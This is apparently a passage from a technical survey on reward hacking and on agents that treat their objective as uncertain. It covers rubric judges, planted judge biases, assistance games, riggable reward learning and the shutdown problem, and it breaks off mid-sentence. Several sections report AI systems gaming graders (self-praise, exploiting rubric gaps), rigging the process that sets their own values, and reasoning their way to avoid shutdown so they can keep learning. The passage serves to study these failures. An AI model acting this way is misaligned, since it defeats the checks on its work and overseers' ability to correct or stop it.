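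Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them, with a range of 36% to 61%. In some of the others, the tests were at fault, so a larger test suite is also an imperfect standard.

A check that took little compute predicted, before training, where the errors would occur. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the reward wrongly given during training.

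These results are compatible with those of Moya and colleagues. In the toy task, one simple trick worked on every prompt, and the model had already seen examples of it. The bugs that MBPP misses differ from task to task, so training can't reinforce a single trick. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training, where models might find more general tricks.

### Grading with a rubric

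No test suite can check medical advice or an explanation of a scientific idea. For such tasks, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria by which a language model grades an answer. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

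$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner asks which painkiller to buy. The rubric gives 5 points for a warning against ibuprofen, 3 for the advice to ask a pharmacist, and −2 for a made-up drug interaction. Totals can range from −2 to 8 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that gives the warning, omits the pharmacist and makes up an interaction totals 3, which becomes 5/10 = 0.5. Removing the made-up interaction would raise the score to 0.7, while adding the advice to ask a pharmacist instead would raise it to 0.8.

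Grading with a rubric combines the two kinds of evaluator, since the criteria are explicit but a learned model decides whether an answer meets them. The rubric can be incomplete, and the judge can misapply it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They kept a reference panel of three leading models from different companies out of training.

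Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit, and measured how many of these all three panel members rejected:

| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
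| Strong, science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge agreed with the panel on most medical criteria, yet by the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. As with the optimizer's curse, the selected answers contain far more of the judge's mistakes than an average sample does. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

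Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases where the judge wrongly gave credit into three groups of similar size: answers that met only part of a criterion, answers credited with something they never stated, and answers that made a related but different point.

Incomplete rubrics remained a problem even with a better judge. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong medical judge over the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

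The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or the answer avoided something undesirable. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and didn't test whether different weights would prevent the decline. They also trained only once per setting, and their reference panel could make the same mistakes as the judges it was used to check.

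### Judges with planted biases

A real judge may have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known ones. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to the ordinary judge's score whenever an answer shows a chosen feature:

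$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, a particular format and praise for the answer itself. Because CHERRL records both parts of the score, researchers can see when a model starts getting the bonus without otherwise improving. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on instruction-following tasks and health questions.

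The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
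| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | – | Did not begin |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Format | – | Did not begin |

Hacking began sooner when good answers tended to contain the feature, perhaps because training on real quality also made the feature more common. There were only six runs, but the order was the same for both tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that hacking did not occur in the other two settings because the feature was too rare for the model to find in the time available.

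The model that learned to praise its own health answers scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge. A short test with a biased judge might not have revealed the problem, which took 460 steps to appear.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs. It had access to the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. Its best version compared early and late answers and placed the start within 20 steps of the actual start on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six cases. The agent's success doesn't conflict with the theorem of Moya and colleagues, because a language model that recognizes empty self-praise uses outside knowledge of what a good answer looks like.

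### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers can look for gaps in a rubric before using it to train a model. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a rubric for the question "What is the capital of France?" The rubric checks only the city, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor method has one language model write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion in a rubric. A second model confirms that the answer is defective. A third revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

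On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and rubrics written in a single attempt reached 70.1%. The rubrics hardly got longer, so the gain came from better criteria. Writing out the bad answers also helped, because the figure was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects without writing an answer that had them.

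Yang and colleagues then trained three language models with the repaired rubrics, and these rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. These included all the measures that correct for length or style, so longer and more heavily formatted answers don't explain the gains. The evidence about reward hacking is still indirect, because a prompted attacker may find different gaps from those a model finds over thousands of training steps. KataGo's defenses similarly failed against attackers it had not trained with. RubricArmor also needs many model calls for each rubric, and a mistaken quality judge can introduce new errors.

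### Learned verifiers for proofs

Mathematics also has tasks that simple answer checks can't cover. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof in ordinary prose, with no final number to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs. The model first describes any flaws, then gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians graded sample proofs on the same scale, and during training the model earned a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ the expert's.

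Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a proof 0 earns full marks even if the flaws it reports don't exist. To fix this, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, another learned model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They trained it on experts' grades of the verifier's reports, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, but the meta-verifier also produced the quality figures, so they are not independent evidence that the reports improved.

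The model that writes the proofs also grades its own work, and earns

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

provided that it keeps to the required format. $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if the self-assessment agrees with the verifier and reports real flaws. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it accurately describes the fatal error, it earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

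As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm reported flaws. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or a 1 if no reported flaw was confirmed. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human ones. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but give no figure.

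The best evidence comes from human experts who graded the finished model's competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks. So a learned verifier can guide a lot of optimization in a field where experts agree on what counts as an error. This doesn't show that the method would work for medical advice or essays.

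### Comparing written and learned graders

The controlled experiments mostly compared graders of the same kind. Helff and colleagues compared two written checks, as did Zhang, while Mahmoud and colleagues compared two model judges. None of them trained the same model on the same task with a written check in one run and a learned grader in another. DeepSeek documented hacking of its learned preference reward, but on general questions that had no written check. Its view that learned rewards are the riskier choice for mathematics is plausible but based on its own experience.

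| | Written checks | Learned graders | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tasks with a known answer or good tests | Almost any text, including proofs and advice | Clear from how they work |
| Cost | No graphics-card memory, but slow to run | A large model to train, load and run | Described by developers, without a direct comparison |
| Errors | The same wrong answer passes every time | Credit for partial, implied or vague points, and for style | Measured, but on different tasks |
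| Repair | Add tests or change a rule | Change the judge, retrain it or rewrite the rubric | Measured separately for each |

Mahmoud and colleagues note that their strong judge was much more expensive to run than the weak one, which is partly why developers still train with weak judges. Written checks also take work that is easy to overlook, because someone has to supply the right answers or write the tests.

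Written checks seem easier to repair than learned judges once someone has found the fault. Renaming the trains removed a class of shortcuts, and anyone can read the new rule to see what it does. Developers may have to replace an entire learned judge to correct one kind of error. In the rubric experiments, the stronger judge wrongly gave credit about one seventh as many times as the weak one, but it made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

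## Agents that treat the true objective as unknown

Training treats the score from the graders in the last section as the goal, even when that score is wrong. Some researchers have proposed agents that instead treat the right utility function as an unknown fact. Such an agent holds a probability distribution over possible utility functions and updates it on evidence about what people want. Because the agent may be wrong about its objective, it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

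### Dewey's value learners

Daniel Dewey proposed an early design of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He contrasted it with an observation-utility maximizer, an agent with a fixed utility function $U$ over histories, which are complete records of its actions and observations. That agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, as Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI does. Dewey's value learner replaces the single score $U(h)$ for a history $h$ with an average over many utility functions:

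$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{\text{now}}, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h_{\text{now}}$ is the record so far and $h$ is a possible complete record. Instead of $U$, people write $P(U \mid h)$, the rule that determines what counts as evidence for each utility function.

The rule uses the complete record $h$, not just what the agent knows now. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with the example of a drone that has to bring its owner a sandwich. One utility function rewards delivery to the owner's home, and the other rewards delivery to the workplace. Suppose the drone gives each a probability of 50%, the right delivery earns 10 points, and checking where the owner is loses 1 point.

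| Plan | Scored with today's probabilities | Scored with the probabilities at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fly straight home | 5 | 5 |
| Check, then fly to the right place | 4 | 9 |

A value learner checks with the owner first because it takes into account that the answer will settle which utility function is right. If it considered only the current probabilities, either destination would be worth 5 points and checking would seem to waste a point.

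*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a more general result of this kind, that refining one's own values before acting has positive expected utility under fairly broad conditions. Statisticians had long known a similar result for information about the world, which can't lower a rational agent's expected utility if it is free.

The inner sum in Dewey's formula gives one number for each history, so a value learner is mathematically an observation-utility maximizer with a more complicated utility function. A mistake in the rule of evidence is a mistake in that function. The design is also hard to approximate. An agent that looks only ten steps ahead would gain by changing itself to look nine steps ahead on the next step, then eight, and so on. Otherwise, its later selves would work toward a part of the future that it doesn't care about now.

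### Reading a written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward function can also be evidence of the true objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer picks a reward because it produces good behavior in the situations the designer has in mind. The reward is therefore strong evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and weak evidence elsewhere.

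"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her test world contains only dirt, grass and targets, so her reward function doesn't cover lava. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the reward function literally, it drives straight through.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues score a route by adding up its features, such as steps on grass, multiplied by weights $w$. Given the written weights $\tilde w$ and the test world $\tilde M$, the probability that $w$ are the weights Alice intended is

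$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ contains the average features of the routes that the written reward produces in the test world, and $\beta$ is higher if the robot trusts Alice to design rewards well. The divisor $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Without it, the formula would favor any $w$ that gives every route a high reward.

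Since no route in Alice's test world touches lava, the weight on lava changes neither the exponential nor the divisor. The robot's belief about lava therefore stays where it started. Suppose it began with equal probabilities for weights of −10, 0 and +10, and it can now choose between a short route that crosses one square of lava and a detour:

| Route | Lava at −10 | Lava at 0 | Lava at +10 | Average | Worst case |
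|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes average utility across the candidate utility functions still crosses the lava, because this is the same as planning with their mean. Uncertainty helps here only if the robot is also cautious, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

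The tests used small grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. In the hardest version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label, and none of the numbers was designed to detect lava. The cautious robot still did substantially better than one that took the reward literally. Both did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier often mistook some lava for a target.

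The same method helped against a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave the same reading for every square in training, but afterwards one of them misclassified lava as a target. Since Alice's reward would have worked equally well in training with either sensor, the robot went only to squares that both classified as targets.

This caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Worst-case planning depends on the reference point, because rewards are relative and shifting the zero point of a feature can change which route looks safest. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

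### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the person who knows the objective is present and acting while the agent learns. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 and 2016, the second time as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person $H$ and an assistant $R$ act in the same world and share one reward function,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where $s$ is the state and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. The goal $\theta$ might be the blueprint of a house or the tests that a program should pass. Only the person knows it at the start.

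The assistant earns reward for achieving the person's goal $\theta$, not for approval, so fooling the person doesn't help it. It also gains by watching, asking or waiting when it isn't sure what the person wants. But finding the best behavior under this uncertainty takes enormous computation, and the assistant needs a model of how the person's actions depend on the goal. Until recently, researchers had solved only toy versions with about ten or fewer possible goals.

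### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger game based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. Both can move around an 11 by 10 by 10 grid and place or break blocks, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

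Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm mentioned earlier, and it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, the assistant didn't yet know what the house looked like, so the clearest pattern in its rewards was that placing blocks usually lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might prevent the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

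AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, whose network suggests moves and estimates values, with two further outputs. One predicts which type of block belongs at each position, and the other predicts the person's next action. The search uses both to simulate the future. It estimates the reward for a step by averaging over the predicted goals:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

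where $h'$ is the history after the step. If the network is 80% sure that a position needs a plank, placing one has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it is only 40% sure, the figure is −0.2, so the assistant does better to watch a little longer.

Training also needed a simulated person. Models that assumed people act nearly optimally predicted real players badly and built far too fast. Models that imitated recordings of five players predicted their actions well but completed only 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a combination of imitation and search, which reached 91%. They then tested several assistants with this simulated person on houses from outside the training set:

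| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action, like code completion | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with the assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

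These results are good evidence that an agent can plan under uncertainty about a very large set of goals. They are weaker evidence about learning values, because each blueprint defined success exactly and the training program could read it. All the goals were houses from the same collection, so the tests don't show how the assistant would treat someone who wanted to build something else. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare the assistant with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this task.

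They also sketch a version for chatbots, in which a language model plays a user with a hidden task and another language model judges whether the chatbot completed it. The chatbot would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and fooling the simulated user wouldn't raise its score. But the judge would be a learned grader like those in the last section, so the chatbot might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

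### Steering what the agent learns

An agent that learns its objective while acting can influence the evidence it learns from. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by asking whether the agent would increase its expected utility by pressing a magic button that rewrote people's brains. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes a learning agent as a series of agents, each of which uses new information to choose its successor's values. The present agent may then try to control that choice.

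Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this happens. They describe a learning process by the probability $P(R \mid h)$ that it gives each reward function $R$ after a history $h$. The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the history merely provides evidence about which environment the agent is in:

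$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable. This means that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, at every point along the way. Dewey had noted that a value learner with well-behaved probabilities can't deliberately make one utility function more likely, which is the same idea.

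In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as the goal. Success as a banker earns 10 points and success as a doctor earns 1, because banking is easier.

- If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable. The child can't push the answer toward banking, but the choice of parent can still change it.
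- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

Riggable learning can lead to absurd behavior. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father earns 1. Yet under either reward function, asking her scores a point less than asking him. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce such guaranteed losses under some relabeling of its reward functions.

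An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is for that color to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two goals. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because it can then achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

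Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid with two parents, money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but the agent never asked, because asking would have made the doctor's low reward certain. It went for the money and credited itself with 4.9 points, while its true score was −0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the agent learn from what would have happened without its interference. An agent that maximizes the reward people will write down in an hour can write the note itself. If it instead maximizes the reward they would have written had it never been switched on, forging the note doesn't change its reward. In the grid, an agent that followed what the mother would have said on a fixed visit neither asked pointless questions nor refused to ask. But someone has to define "asking" and "mother"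 in terms the agent can use, which is the same problem designers of a paperclip counter face. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with Millidge's hope that people could correct a learned utility function after deployment.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an agent can't work out what a person wants from behavior alone, even if it can't influence the evidence and observes everything the person would do in every situation. Behavior results from a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns it into a policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and people's planners make systematic mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

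A man who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and choose well, may hate coffee and always choose what he likes least, or may care about nothing and drink coffee out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behavior, so more observations won't separate them. Without further assumptions, whatever an agent trying to learn what he wants does, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the worst regret possible.

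Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a man's behavior is the wrong one. Adding a few words, such as "and he wants nothing", turns a description of his behavior into a complete explanation, while a realistic account of his tastes and errors has to contain more. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner in the realistic account produces another account of about the same complexity, in which he wants the opposite. The argument is partly informal, because the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language used for the descriptions.

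They conclude that the agent needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that can't be learned from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so the problem need not prevent useful learning in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues built their simulated player on the assumption that people try to finish the house but do so in the way recorded players do, and this worked for sixteen real people. The researchers could check that assumption because they knew the goal in Minecraft, but nobody has a comparable specification of what a person wants out of life.

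### Accepting shutdown, and when that stops

Much of the interest in uncertain agents comes from a result about off switches. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose its plan is worth +10 with 60% probability and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good and stops it only when it is bad, letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

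The advantage of deferring depends on how often the person errs. With an error rate of $e$, deferring is worth $6 - 10e$, so the robot should defer as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. A more confident robot is harder to stop. If it is 95% sure that its plan is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth $9.5 - 10e$, so it defers only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

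The essay *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that treating the true objective as unknown gives little safety in a very capable agent, because the agent has a better option than deferring. In an example with invented numbers, the agent considers three utility functions equally likely. It would score 10 points by optimizing the right one and 0 by optimizing either of the others. People know which is right but are less capable, so they would score 7 by themselves.

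| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guess a utility function and optimize it | 3.3 |
| Allow shutdown and leave the rest to people | 7 |
| Watch people, work out which function is right, then optimize it | 10 |

An agent that treats the true objective as unknown would rather study people to learn it than let them switch the agent off. If the agent expects to finish learning later, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Making human behavior uninformative about the objective wouldn't solve this problem, because the agent would then have no reason to defer to that behavior.

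Such an agent does no harm if it ends up with the right utility function, but that function may not be among its candidates, or its rule of evidence may lead it to a wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. It would accept advice about the color but treat objections to the paperclips as irrelevant. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's related result that an agent with a wrong prior about people's values or rationality can resist correction even inside an assistance game. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should under certain conditions, but these include that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily.

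*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat a request to shut down as a credible warning, and that many such agents would then want the shutdown to succeed because a catastrophe would be so harmful. This argument works well for an agent with a roughly correct idea of human preferences, but less well for the colored-paperclip maximizer, whose idea of them is wrong from the start.

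In other proposals, whether the agent accepts shutdown does not depend on what it has left to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) ranks obedience to shutdown commands strictly above all other goals, so no amount of success at them can outweigh it. The agent's uncertainty about human utility affects only the lower-ranked goals. Elliott Thornley's proposal, which *The Veto Variable* also describes, gives the agent no preference between longer and shorter futures and does not require uncertainty about the objective. Both proposals require people to specify part of the agent's preferences correctly in advance.

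### Mistaking means for ends

An agent that infers goals from choices can also go wrong by confusing what people want with what they do to get it. For example, if Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she likes the taste, an assistant should cook more vegetables. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even slight confusion of this kind can make an agent behave very badly.

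Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step and reaches an instrumental goal, which costs 1 point. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and then returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves on. An extended version of the paper (2025) gives its average reward per step as

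$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

which is about 9.8 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 1{,}000$.

The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, apart from its scale and zero point,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ the value function, which here measures future reward relative to the long-run average. The table shows what happens if only 2% of the learned reward comes from value. The values are relative to the common state.

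| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 979.4 | 18.6 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.8 |

The learned reward still ranks the terminal goal far above everything else. But an agent that keeps moving collects only about 10 points of learned reward per step, because it spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. It collects 18.6 per step if it stays at the instrumental goal forever, but its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average.

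The theorem establishes that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, this happens whenever $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. The proof shows that $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$ suffice. For the numbers in the example, direct calculation gives a threshold of about 1.1%.

The usual way of learning rewards from comparisons can conflate reward with value far more than that. Suppose a person compares two single steps from the same state and prefers the one that leads somewhere more promising. The Bradley-Terry method attributes the whole preference to the reward of the state reached. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

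Hand-written rewards can have the same flaw, as the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners did. The safe form of shaping described earlier avoids the problem because it doesn't reward an agent for staying where it is.

In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Real therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. An AI that had learned to value the first step for its own sake might repeat one-minute exercises forever, since a cured patient would leave and bring it no more reward.

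The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to rarely fit their exact definition of conflation. They think the failure is likely wherever an agent can reach the real goal only rarely but can easily stay at a promising step along the way. For example, if people want an agent to switch off and it has learned to value the steps that lead to shutdown, it may stay on to keep taking them.

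## Fixed rewards with a learned critic in proposed agent designs

The agents in the last section try to learn their objective. Other researchers have proposed general-purpose agents with a reward that people define and a learned critic that predicts how much of that reward each plan will earn. Go programs already combine the two, but it is much harder to write a reward for an agent that acts in the real world.

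### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed such a design while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to keep its discomfort low. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module gives each state $s$ a number, where lower is better:

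$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The first sum is the intrinsic cost. Its terms $IC_i$ are hard-wired and, for a robot, might cover overheating, a low battery or too much force on a joint. LeCun also suggests drives to stand up, to explore, to seek human company and praise, and to find people's pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* mentions violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints as another possible term. The second sum is the critic, whose trainable terms $TC_j$ predict future intrinsic cost. A module called the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the current task.

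To train the critic, the agent stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. It later retrieves a state from time $\tau$ along with the cost at a later time $\tau + \delta$, and adjusts the critic to reduce

$$\|IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\|^2$$

Suppose a cleaning robot is far from its charger with 12% battery left, and it soon runs flat, which has an intrinsic cost of 10. If the critic had predicted 6, the squared-error loss is 16, and training raises the prediction. LeCun mentions that the critic could instead predict discounted future costs, as an ordinary value function does.

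The planner adds up $C$ over the predicted states. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to an action would change the total and gradually improve the plan. It then carries out the first action or two and plans again. Suppose the robot looks one step ahead. If it keeps cleaning, the intrinsic cost is 0, but the critic adds 8 for the low battery. If it heads for the charger, the intrinsic cost is 1 for the unfinished floor, and the critic adds nothing. The robot goes to charge because its total is lower, even though the cost of a low battery is still only a prediction.

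LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may change the intrinsic cost, because the agent might otherwise drift into bad behavior. Fixing the intrinsic cost does not fully prevent this, because it is computed from a description of the world that a trained perception module supplies. A term for human pain works only as long as that module represents pain in the form the term was designed for. De Blanc's thermostat had the same problem. The configurator can also change the weights of the drives, and a drive with a weight of zero has no effect.

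### LeCun's program since 2022

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he left to build world models and considers large language models a dead end. In a September 2026 lecture, reproduced in Chinese in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he still argued for agents that predict the consequences of their actions and plan a sequence that reaches a goal. His preferred kind of world model, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, because much of the next video frame is unpredictable, such as whether someone is about to walk into the room.

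The world model has received far more attention than the cost module. In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, researchers there released V-JEPA 2-AC, a JEPA model that plans the movements of a robot arm. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A person sets the task by giving the robot a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions $a$ that minimize

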